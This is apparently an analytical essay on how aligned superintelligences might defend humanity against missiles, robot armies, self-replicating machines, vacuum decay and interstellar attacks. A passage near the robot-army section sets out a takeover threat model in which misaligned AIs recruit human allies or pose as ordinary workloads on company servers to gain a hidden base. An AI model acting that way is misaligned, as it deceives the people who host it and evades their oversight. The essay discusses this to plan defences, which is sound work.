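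Aligned superintelligences would also need permission to install repairs, because most of the machines belong to other people. A hospital may refuse to restart a scanner that is working well enough, and a government may not let a foreign AI system touch its power grid. An aligned superintelligence could perhaps break in and install the repairs anyway, but the owners would have trouble telling it apart from an attacker and good reason to stop trusting it.

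The law sometimes lets defenders act without an owner's consent. In 2021 the FBI, with a court's approval, removed intruders' software from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners, but it did not repair the flaw that had let the intruders in. Companies that handle traffic for websites can also block some attacks on sites that haven't been updated, but only for their customers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and other companies helped to prepare protections before the PHP flaws became public.

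To prevent extinction, the protectors need agreement only from the people who run dangerous laboratories, power grids, robot fleets and advanced AI systems. Governments already regulate many of these and could require operators to make repairs promptly, keep manual controls, and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. The same rules would be harder to impose on governments' own weapons and laboratories, because usually no outside authority can make governments comply.

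## Nuclear weapons, robot forces and self-replicating machines

Governments rarely let outsiders near their nuclear weapons, so the protectors may have to intercept missiles after launch. Better planning would help, but their success would depend mainly on having the energy and industrial output to build enough interceptors. Energy and industrial output would also be the main factors in a war between robot armies.

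### The arithmetic of missile defence

Suppose an attacker launches 1,500 warheads, close to the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to deploy each until it expired in February 2026. Each interceptor destroys its target 90 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and the defenders fire n interceptors at every warhead, the expected number that get through is

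1,500 × 0.1^n

| Shots per warhead | Interceptors fired | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 150 | practically zero |
| 2 | 3,000 | 15 | practically zero |
| 3 | 4,500 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 7,500 | 0.015 | 98.5% |

A rich country could afford 4,500 interceptors, which would cost $135 billion at $30 million each, roughly the price of the US Navy's best interceptor. But neither the 90 per cent figure nor the assumption of independence is realistic.

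A missile releases its warheads within a few minutes of launch, and they coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes. Space has no air, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the attacker adds ten decoys per warhead and the defenders can't tell them apart, there are 16,500 targets. Firing three times at each would require 49,500 interceptors and cost almost $1.5 trillion, while the balloons cost the attacker very little. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* describes telling decoys from warheads as a still unsolved problem.

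Faults shared by all the interceptors are just as serious. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a design flaw makes every interceptor miss, the expected number of warheads that get through, with three shots at each, rises from 1.5 to about 76. Firing more interceptors of the same kind barely lowers that number.

According to War on the Rocks, the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in about seventy years, and no system has shown that it could stop even one missile in a real nuclear attack. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports that the country has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. That is enough to fire three at each of 14 warheads.

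### Why interceptors in space cost so much

Defenders could avoid the decoys by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning. But modern solid-fuel missiles burn for less than three minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby, usually in orbit. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so most are out of range at any moment.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, work out how many it takes. In one of their cases a missile burns for 100 seconds, the defenders need 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second. It has 70 seconds left, so it can reach a missile up to 280 kilometres away, within a circle of about 250,000 square kilometres. To cover North Korea, the satellites' orbits have to pass over a band of the Earth about 1,400 times that size. So only one satellite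 in 1,400 is within reach when the missile goes up, and stopping four missiles launched together takes over 5,000 satellites. Firing two interceptors at each missile would double that. (North Korea may not be able to build such a fast-burning missile yet. Slower missiles would need far fewer satellites.)

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield like the one President Trump ordered in 2025, now called Golden Dome, would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of that would go to a space layer of 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage ten missiles at once. Because the satellites fall out of orbit after about five years, the system would need about 30,000 of them over the 20 years.

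That is $74 billion per missile. If a missile costs the attacker $100 million (a guess), the cost ratio k is about 740. Cheaper rockets would hardly change this ratio, because the estimate already assumes a low launch price and launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total. Most of the money goes on satellites, which cost $22 million each.

The Pentagon's figure is much lower. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates $185 billion through 2035. The programme's first stage is only meant to deter a strike on America's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. Guetlein says that the Congressional Budget Office isn't estimating what he is building. According to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, he won't go ahead with space interceptors if they cost too much.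 Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a space layer that stops nearly everything would cost up to $6 trillion.

The attacker can also attack the satellites. A 1990 study from an American weapons laboratory, cited by Stein and colleagues, found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors for about a fortieth of what the interceptors cost. Today's anti-satellite missiles probably cost more than that. But an attacker could also fire cheap unarmed rockets until the interceptors overhead ran out, or set off a nuclear weapon in orbit.

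Negotiation has reduced the nuclear threat far more than missile interceptors have. The world had over 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and has around 12,500 now, a cut of more than 80 per cent, although the end of the Cold War helped.

### Hunger after a nuclear war

If fifteen warheads got through a country's defenses, it would be a horrible failure for that country but wouldn't threaten the species. RAND found no plausible route to extinction even if every existing warhead went off. Hunger might cause most of the deaths after a large nuclear war, many of them in countries that nobody bombed.

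The proposed mechanism, *nuclear winter*, starts with soot from burning cities. Rain washes out low-lying soot within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and block sunlight, which cools the ground and ruins harvests. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

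Reisner and colleagues expect much less soot to form and spread. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Both sides largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

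Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting the case for a nuclear first strike, which would look suicidal if the smoke starved the attacker too. He may be right about their incentives, but that isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the research without doing new modelling, and found that some of the largest uncertainties were about the fires. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and nobody knows much about how rubble burns. According to the review, many older studies also assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist today. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

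Even in the worst of these estimates, about 3 billion people survive. Extinction would require further disasters or an attacker that keeps hunting the survivors.

Defenders could also reduce the famine, even without stopping any missiles, by producing *resilient foods*. These need little sunlight, and include seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that eat natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that diets built from them could meet most nutritional needs after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper air, given preparation and an effective response. The paper leaves open how much industry and trade would survive, and much of the plan depends on that.

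Countries far from the fighting might survive without outside help. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined how New Zealand could feed itself with hardy crops such as wheat and carrots if all trade stopped. The country would have to plant a lot more of them than it does now.

The speed at which food production grows matters a great deal. Suppose harvests fail completely and the world has six months of stored food. Factories for resilient foods can feed 1 per cent of people in the first month. If output doubles every month, they can feed everyone by the eighth month, and careful rationing would cover the gap. If output doubles every three months, feeding everyone takes about twenty months, and billions starve. Starting with factories that can already feed 10 per cent of people shortens this to about ten months. An aligned superintelligence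 could help a lot with design and planning, but would do much better if some of the factories existed before the war.

### Could AI make missile defence work?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks AI could defend against nuclear missiles. He expects it to improve sensors and targeting, and says robot factories "could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile".

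Wilkins cites an American Physical Society figure of at least 1,600 space interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile. Russia and China may have about 750 long-range missiles in total, so a shield against both would need 1.2 million interceptors. At $22 million each, they would cost $26 trillion. Spread over a satellite's life of about five years, that is about $5 trillion a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of world output. Stein and colleagues use a very low price of $1.3 million each, to be generous to the defender, which would reduce the cost to about $300 billion a year. An industry many times larger than today's could pay for that, even with k in the hundreds.

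Missile defence might eventually be feasible if the robot factories worked and a million satellites could be protected from attack, but both still need to be proven. Even then, the period before the defence was finished would be a problem.

A half-built shield is of little use against a full attack, but it could be very useful to a country that strikes first. The shield in the table that fires two shots per warhead lets 15 of 1,500 through. If its owner first destroys 95 per cent of the enemy's warheads on the ground, only 75 are left to fire back, and on average fewer than one gets through. The enemy can work this out too, and Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) notes that people treated missile defence as an escalation in the Cold War for this reason. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a motive to attack before that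 happens, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about last-ditch attempts at sabotage.

The short flight times add another danger. If defenders have 15 seconds to release an interceptor, no human can make the decision in time, and an automated system might shoot down an ordinary space launch.

The protectors could offer to shield every country at once. When Ronald Reagan offered to share his missile defences with the Soviet Union in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. A superintelligence might do better if both sides trusted it, though earning that trust could take longer than building the interceptors. It could let each side inspect the system and make sure that neither controlled it alone.

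### Robot armies and doubling times

A missile stockpile grows only when someone builds more missiles, but an army of robots whose factories build more factories can grow exponentially. A small delay in starting can then decide the war. If two sides have equal initial industries that double at the same rate, but one begins ten doublings later, it faces a force about a thousand times (2^10) as large as its own.

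A larger initial stock can make up for a late start. Let the defenders begin with S times as much industry as the attacker, let T be the doubling time, and let L be how long the attacker grows before the defenders start. The defenders stay ahead if

S > 2^(L/T)

| Defenders' initial advantage | Doublings it offsets | Longest delay if industry doubles yearly | Longest delay if it doubles monthly |
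|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 month |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |

Falling slightly behind may be worse than these ratios suggest. In a simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, every unit can fire at every enemy unit, and a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. In this model, a side with twice as many equally good robots wipes out the other and keeps 87 per cent of its own. Real battles are messier, and fortifications help the defender, but a side that is even one doubling behind could still be wiped out.

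The defenders also have to keep growing as fast as the attacker. A misaligned AI can put everything it makes into more factories, while the defenders have to feed eight billion people and leave them somewhere to live. If this makes the defenders' industry grow half as fast, a lead of 99 to 1 disappears after the attacker's industry has doubled about 13 times.

Even if the protectors were winning the arms race, matching the attacker for long could help kill the people they protect, because both sides' industries would heat the planet. After only about eight doublings of humanity's present energy use, each side's industry would need about 6,000 terawatts. If nuclear plants supplied that power, the combined waste heat would warm the planet by about 6 degrees directly, and perhaps by three times as much once knock-on effects, such as extra water vapour in the air, had built up.

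Aligned superintelligences would do far better to stop an attacker while it is small. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that the outcome ultimately depends on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. But it concedes that the AIs would be vulnerable early on, because people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a safe base, which they might get by recruiting human allies to rent property or by pretending to do normal work on a company's own machines.

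Heavy industry is harder to hide than servers. Suppose an attacker starts with a secret factory that uses 1 megawatt and doubles its power use every month. After ten months it uses a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, and needs another fourteen doublings to match humanity's present energy use. Protectors who watched power lines, mines and waste heat would then have more than a year to find it and act. If it doubled every week, they would have about three months.

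Nobody has shown that industry can double this fast. The world economy takes more than twenty years to double. A solar panel takes about a year to return the energy that went into making it, so an industry powered by today's panels couldn't double much faster than once a year. No factory yet makes a complete copy of itself without human help. But some bacteria double in twenty minutes, so no law of physics prevents fast copying, and superintelligences might design factories much better than ours.

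### Machines that copy themselves

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a factory the size of a bacterium. It would build things atom by atom, including copies of itself. If it could make those copies from plants and soil, it might turn the whole living world into more machines. People call this scenario "grey goo".

Self-replicating nanomachines are the most speculative weapon in this section. Nobody has built one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that the version Eric Drexler proposed couldn't work because the atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. The two debated this in print in 2003 without settling it. Drexler later came to think that an accident was unlikely. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix pointed out that a tiny factory could be bolted to a table and fed special chemicals, so there would be no reason to make it able to operate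 in the wild. But someone who wanted to destroy the world could still try to build a machine that operates there.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world. ("Ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem.) Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machines takes energy, which ends up as heat. Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules per kilogram. On that assumption, machines slow enough to raise global temperatures by only 4 degrees would need about 20 months to finish. If they finished in 20 days, they would release the same heat thirty times as fast, which would make them harder to hide.

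Growth complicates this because a swarm gives off most of its heat in its last few doublings. The following table uses Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram and a dry mass of a trillion tonnes for the world's living matter. Satellites that look for wildfires can detect hot spots of around 10 megawatts.

| Doubling time | Mass of the swarm when it gives off 10 megawatts | Time left before it has consumed everything |
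|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 tonnes | 41 hours |
| 1 day | 12 tonnes | 36 days |
| 20 days | 250 tonnes | 21 months |

A fast swarm can be detected when it is smaller, but it leaves the defenders much less time. The first row is probably too pessimistic, because the machines would also have to travel. To reach the far side of the world in 41 hours, they would have to move at nearly 500 kilometres an hour, and Freitas counts this as another limit on their speed. More efficient machines would be somewhat harder to detect. If they needed only a tenth as much energy, the defenders would lose a little over three doublings of warning.

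A swarm could also spread out thinly, so that no single spot was hot, or grow on the sea floor, where satellites can't detect it. Freitas therefore recommended constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface, followed later by a wider system that would sample land, sea and air for the machines themselves. He also called for a moratorium on experiments with artificial life made from non-biological hardware, and for long-term research into countermeasures. He concluded that every scenario he had examined appeared to allow early detection. That seems fair for the scenarios he chose, but his reassurance about what would happen after detection depends on countermeasures that nobody has invented.

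### Drexler's standing defences

Drexler proposed putting countermeasures in place beforehand. His *active shields* would be tiny machines, spread through the environment, that find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs.

The advantage is speed. An invader that starts as a single gram and doubles every hour would weigh 2 grams if defenders took an hour to respond, but nearly 17 tonnes if they took a day. The shield would also be finite, like air filters in buildings. One gram of machines for every square metre of the Earth's surface comes to about 500 million tonnes, roughly a quarter of the mass of steel the world makes each year.

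In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy objected that such a shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because it could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. This risk is hard to avoid because a shield that rarely attacks the wrong thing will probably miss some invaders, and a clever attacker would disguise its machines as pollen or bacteria. Drexler expected careful design and testing in sealed laboratories to help, but no laboratory contains anything like the variety of living things that the shield would encounter in a rainforest.

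In 2002 Nick Bostrom made a different objection, that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a shield that could stop it. The replicator only has to consume material and make copies of itself, while the shield has to recognise every such machine, everywhere, without harming anything else. If he is right, the protectors need a long lead over everyone else, and would have to use much of it to build a defence against weapons that may be impossible.

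The shield would also be an attractive target. Its machines would already be in every field and probably in everyone's lungs, so an attacker who learned to control them wouldn't need to build a weapon. The protectors could reduce this danger by building machines that can't copy themselves and producing replacements in a few guarded factories. The shield would then grow more slowly than the swarm it was fighting, so the protectors would have to make it much larger in advance.

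## Physics disasters and attack across space

A virus takes weeks to spread around the world, and a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. An object launched from another star at nearly the speed of light might give a few minutes' warning. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space, would give no warning. The last two look hardest to intercept, though both are far beyond present technology and vacuum decay may be impossible.

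### How vacuum decay would work

Physicists describe the world as a set of fields that fill all of space, with particles as ripples in them. The vacuum is the state these fields settle into when there are no particles. It may be the lowest-energy state possible, in which case it is stable. Or it may be *metastable*, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside with a deeper valley beyond the ridge. The ball could stay there for an extremely long time, but a hard enough push would send it over the ridge, and quantum mechanics allows a small chance of it passing through without a push.

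If a small region of space fell into the lower state, it would form a bubble. The bubble's wall costs energy in proportion to its area, while the interior releases energy in proportion to its volume, so the total for a bubble of radius r is roughly

E = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

where σ is the energy per unit area of wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume. A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears. A larger one releases more energy as it grows, and the released energy accelerates the wall to almost the speed of light.

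Light from the bubble's edge would stay ahead of the wall only by about the bubble's original radius, which could be smaller than an atomic nucleus, so nobody would see it coming. A bunker would be useless because the bubble would change the masses of particles and the forces between them, and both the bunker and the people inside depend on those. Interception and survival measures would both fail, so the only remaining defenses would be to prevent the bubble from forming or to be far enough away from it.

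### What cosmic rays and the Earth's age can rule out

In *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* (1983), the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could start such a bubble. They pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have collided at far higher energies than accelerators reach for billions of years. The most energetic one on record carried about 3 × 10^20 electronvolts. If it hit a proton at rest, the collision would have about 55 times the energy of one in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator today. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, they should have done so long ago.

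This is good evidence that existing accelerators are safe. It doesn't cover machines that do something nature never does, such as reaching still higher energies or arranging many particles in a precise pattern.

Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can observe a universe in which their own planet has been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay wiped out a typical region every 10,000 years, the only survivors would be in lucky regions, and they would all see a long and peaceful past. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tried to solve this problem.

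For some other physics disasters, the planets provide evidence about the risk that doesn't depend on our own survival. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical droplet of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a strangelet or a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and Neptune could have done so without killing anyone on Earth. The planets can't provide such evidence about vacuum decay, because anyone who could see it happen elsewhere would already be dead.

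Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose regions of space lasted only a billion years on average. A region would then be about 55 times (e⁴) as likely to be intact after 5.1 billion years as after 9.1 billion, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that the average time between such catastrophes is more than 1.1 billion years. They also accepted an earlier estimate that nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, which puts the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

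*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only if the catastrophe would also have stopped the planet from forming. The objection is fair for hostile robots, which would probably attack only once a planet existed. It only slightly weakens the argument about vacuum decay, because an Earth can't form in a region that has already decayed.

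But the bound covers only disasters that happen without human help and those that accelerators might cause by reproducing natural events. Tegmark and Bostrom say it doesn't apply to dangers that arise only once someone has invented the necessary technology.

### Whether anyone could cause it deliberately

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. Their average answer was 45.6 per cent, but they fell into three groups. Seven said 70 per cent or more, since the standard theory of particle physics predicts metastability. Seven said 10 per cent or less, mostly because they expect that theory to fail at the high energies involved. The other six said 50 per cent, often meaning that nobody can know.

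The physicists then assumed that the vacuum is metastable and estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. Eleven said zero, some of them arguing that the hot early universe would have triggered decay if anything could. Five said 90 per cent or more, arguing that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything physics allows. Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8 per cent, but this doesn't fit their own counts. Five answers of at least 90, one of 50 and one of 10 would make the mean at least 25.5. The mean hardly matters when the answers are so far apart. Some physicists may also have answered low for fear of headlines about existing accelerators.

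The survey's lead author, Jordan Stone, explained in the comments on his essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that he found the argument of the five convincing. Lukas Finnveden replied that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. This is a good reply, because a lower-energy state can exist without there being a way to reach it.

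How easily the protectors could prevent an attempt depends on what the attempt requires. Some of the physicists imagined accelerators as wide as the Sun, which would be very hard to hide. *Destroying the universe*, a forum post, calculates that one form of vacuum decay needs less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift a 100-kilogram weight by a metre. But Higgs bosons would have to be packed into a minute region in exactly the right arrangement, and the post finds no apparent way to do that. If someone found a way, watching for giant machines would not help, and the protectors would have to control the knowledge or the laboratories.

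Few attackers would have a motive to trigger vacuum decay. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted anything to go on existing would destroy that too by triggering it. *Vacuum Decay*, the survey's forum version, suggests that someone might build a device to trigger it as a threat, or use it to end suffering on a vast scale. Even if nobody meant to carry out the threat, the device could go off by accident.

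### How far away is far enough

A settlement near Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would outlive the Earth by a little over four years, the time the bubble would take to get there. A settlement a thousand light years away would outlive the Earth by a thousand years, and its people would not know during that time that the Earth had been destroyed.

Permanent escape is possible only because space is expanding. The expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves the Earth today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). A bubble that started here today could eventually destroy everything within that distance, but nothing beyond it.

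The limit shrinks as the expansion carries galaxies away. Ord calculates that in 10 billion years, about 80 per cent of the galaxies within reach today will be out of reach, which means the limit will have shrunk to about 9.6 billion light years. (These are distances as of today, ignoring later expansion.) Settlers in a galaxy 10 billion light years away would be safe from anything that started on Earth after that. But even at almost the speed of light, they would need more than 10 billion years to get there.

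Slower settlers would stay in danger for longer. At a tenth of light speed, they could never get further than 1.65 billion light years from Earth, and a disaster that began on Earth at any time in the next 40 billion years or so could still reach them there. After about 150 billion years, the Milky Way and its small group of neighbouring galaxies will be cut off from all other groups, and a disaster in one group will no longer be able to spread to another.

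Ord warns that this assumes the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which is the leading theory but not settled. Even if the theory is right, no settlement founded in the next million years could get out of reach in time to protect anyone living there, so prevention is, for practical purposes, the only defence.

### Asteroids as weapons

Kinetic attack, or attack by collision, is much less exotic, since asteroids already hit the Earth. In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto one. They worried that deflection technology might be more dangerous than the asteroids.

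An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance per century is about one in a million. If building a deflection system creates more than a one in a million chance per century that somebody misuses it on that scale, and the system has no other benefits, it makes extinction more likely.

An attacker would have plenty of asteroids to choose from. For every one that is going to hit the Earth, roughly 25,000 of the same size will pass within a million kilometres. To turn one of these into a hit ten years ahead, the attacker has to change its speed by about 3 metres per second, if it is due to miss by the full million kilometres. (This ignores the details of orbits, which can reduce the push.)

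Luckily, the defenders need a much smaller push. They only have to move the asteroid by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres.

| Time left when the defenders push | Change of speed they need | Compared with the attacker's push |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 cm per second | less than 1% |
| 1 year | 20 cm per second | 6% |
| 1 month | 2.4 m per second | 77% |

If the cost is proportional to the push, the cost ratio k stays below 1 until the last few weeks before impact. So asteroid attack favours the defenders if they are tracking the asteroid and have their own equipment ready. An attacker could improve its odds by guarding the asteroid, pushing it again, or sending several at once.

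Nobody can do this yet with an asteroid large enough to threaten human survival. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and changed its speed by about 3 millimetres per second. A 10-kilometre asteroid is roughly 300,000 times as heavy. For now, tracking large asteroids without building the means to move them avoids most of Sagan and Ostro's problem. Later, aligned superintelligences could keep the equipment under joint control, so that no single country could aim it.

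### Projectiles from other stars

A projectile from another star could move thousands of times as fast as an asteroid. Its kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A 1-kilogram object moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light (γ = 2.29) has a kinetic energy of about 1.16 × 10^17 joules, or 28 megatons of TNT, nearly twice the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

Defenders can't see the launch until its light arrives, and by then the projectile is close behind. From 10 light years away, light takes 10 years and a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed takes 11.1 years, so the defenders get at most 1.1 years of warning. The last column of the table is for defenders who miss the launch and first notice the projectile when it is as far away as Neptune.

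| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram | Warning if defenders see the launch | Warning from Neptune's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 megatons | 10 years | 4 hours |
| 90% | 28 megatons | 1.1 years | 28 minutes |
| 99% | 131 megatons | 37 days | 2.5 minutes |

A one-kilogram projectile at 90 per cent of light speed would not threaten the species. To match the impact that killed the dinosaurs, usually estimated at about 100 million megatons, an attacker would need a projectile of about 3,600 tonnes at that speed. Launching it would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in 660 years. No attacker alive today could supply that much, but the Sun emits it in about a thousandth of a second. A civilisation that collected a good part of a star's light could supply it easily.

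A laser attack would give no warning, because no signal could arrive before the light itself. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post, discusses whether such weapons are feasible between stars. Laser beams spread out as they travel. From 10 light years away, a laser with a mirror 10 kilometres wide would light up a spot about 23,000 kilometres across, which is wider than the Earth. Even doubling the sunlight over that spot would take nearly 30,000 times humanity's energy use. No law of physics rules out an interstellar laser, but it would have to be enormous.

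### Dust, movement and decoys

Speed also makes a projectile fragile. At 90 per cent of light speed, hitting one gram of dust releases as much energy as about 28 kilotons of TNT. Defenders could therefore put a screen of dust in its way, and Stone suggests surrounding whole star systems with debris. A screen as wide as the Earth, with one gram of dust per square metre, would have a mass of only about 130 million tonnes. But it would have to be in the right direction and far enough out for most of the wreckage to miss the planet. An attacker could also send a few expendable projectiles ahead to clear a path through the dust.

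Moving out of the way is probably a better defence for people who don't live on a planet. Finnveden argues that destroying something far away requires concentrating a lot of energy on a tiny area, which is hopeless if the target keeps moving unpredictably. An attacker 10 light years away sees where a space habitat was 10 years ago, and its projectile takes another 11.1 years to arrive. Over those 21.1 years, a velocity change of just 1 metre per second in a random direction would put the habitat about 670,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, nearly twice the distance to the Moon. The attacker would need over a trillion unguided projectiles to be fairly sure of hitting a habitat 1 kilometre wide somewhere in that area. A guided projectile could correct its course, but it would have to carry sensors and fuel through years of collisions with interstellar dust.

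The Earth can't change course, and anyone can calculate where it will be in 21 years. Fast projectiles therefore favour the attacker against planets, but probably not against scattered habitats that can change course.

Decoys would help too. In missile defence they favour the attacker, who can add cheap balloons to every warhead. Here the defenders could surround each habitat with a thousand decoys, and the attacker would have to hit them all. Each decoy would have to give off as much heat as a real habitat, which would make it more expensive than a balloon.

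### Whether settling space makes people safer

Moving habitats would give humanity its best chance against a projectile. Settlements on other worlds could also survive disasters that no refuge on Earth could, such as runaway industry overheating the planet. But Stone points out that hardly any disaster would leave the Earth less habitable than Mars, so a refuge on Earth would protect people from most threats just as well and more cheaply.

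The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. Colonists would learn to move asteroids and could hit Earth with them. As they adapted to life elsewhere, they would grow apart from people on Earth, politically and eventually biologically, and nobody could make them obey rules they no longer believed in. Stone recalls Deudney treating a self-sustaining Mars colony as the point of no return.

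In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks*, Émile Torres (2018) argues that people should put off colonising space for as long as they can, because the resulting civilisations might attack each other. Descendants who have altered their bodies and minds in different ways may not understand or trust each other, and no central government could keep the peace because messages would take years to arrive. Each civilisation would have to fear a sudden attack by weapons it had never heard of, and might decide to strike first.

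*Space settlement and the time of perils* questions whether such neighbours would have anything to fight about, since Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about wars over land or trade, but a weaker one to Torres, who describes civilisations attacking out of fear even when they have no quarrel.

Stone's argument doesn't depend on war. If a weapon or accident could destroy a whole galaxy, every new settlement is one more place where it might happen. Even a tiny risk per settlement then makes the galaxy's destruction nearly certain, given enough settlements and time. In the comments, Ord offered a simple model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone everywhere, and survivors can resettle dead planets.

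| Settled planets | Chance per century that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The first few settlements greatly reduce the risk of extinction, but each one after the sixth adds more risk than it removes. With 100 billion settled systems, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent a century would require each system to contribute less than one in ten trillion.

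Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary. The outcome depends on whether a weapon that no distance or defence can stop is physically possible. If it isn't, the right-hand column keeps falling however many planets people settle. Vacuum decay is the only fairly well-understood candidate. Stone also lists self-replicating machines, but Finnveden expects an advanced civilisation to spot and destroy them before they grow too strong. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone leans towards thinking that defence has the advantage in space. He puts the chance that galaxy-destroying threats are real at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

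### Guardians that travel with the settlers

Buck, a commenter on Stone's essay, thought its conclusion was false because people could send AI monitors with every settlement to enforce the law. Aligned superintelligences would matter most in this role, because a monitor on the spot could act without waiting for permission to arrive from home.

The delay matters a great deal if the monitor fails. Suppose settlers 4.25 light years away disable theirs and start building weapons. The news takes 4.25 years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at 90 per cent of light speed takes another 4.7 to arrive. In those nine years, an industry that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold. Another commenter, Jacob Watts, wanted less intrusive monitors that would delete irrelevant data and do nothing more than raise an alarm. Stone replied that someone might trigger vacuum decay before anybody could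 respond. The monitor must therefore have the power to stop people itself, which is much more to ask settlers to accept.

If each settlement had five independent monitors, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing in a century, the chance of all five failing would be one in a quadrillion. That is well below the one in ten trillion that 100 billion systems require. But copies of the same system would not be fully independent, because they would tend to fail for the same reason.

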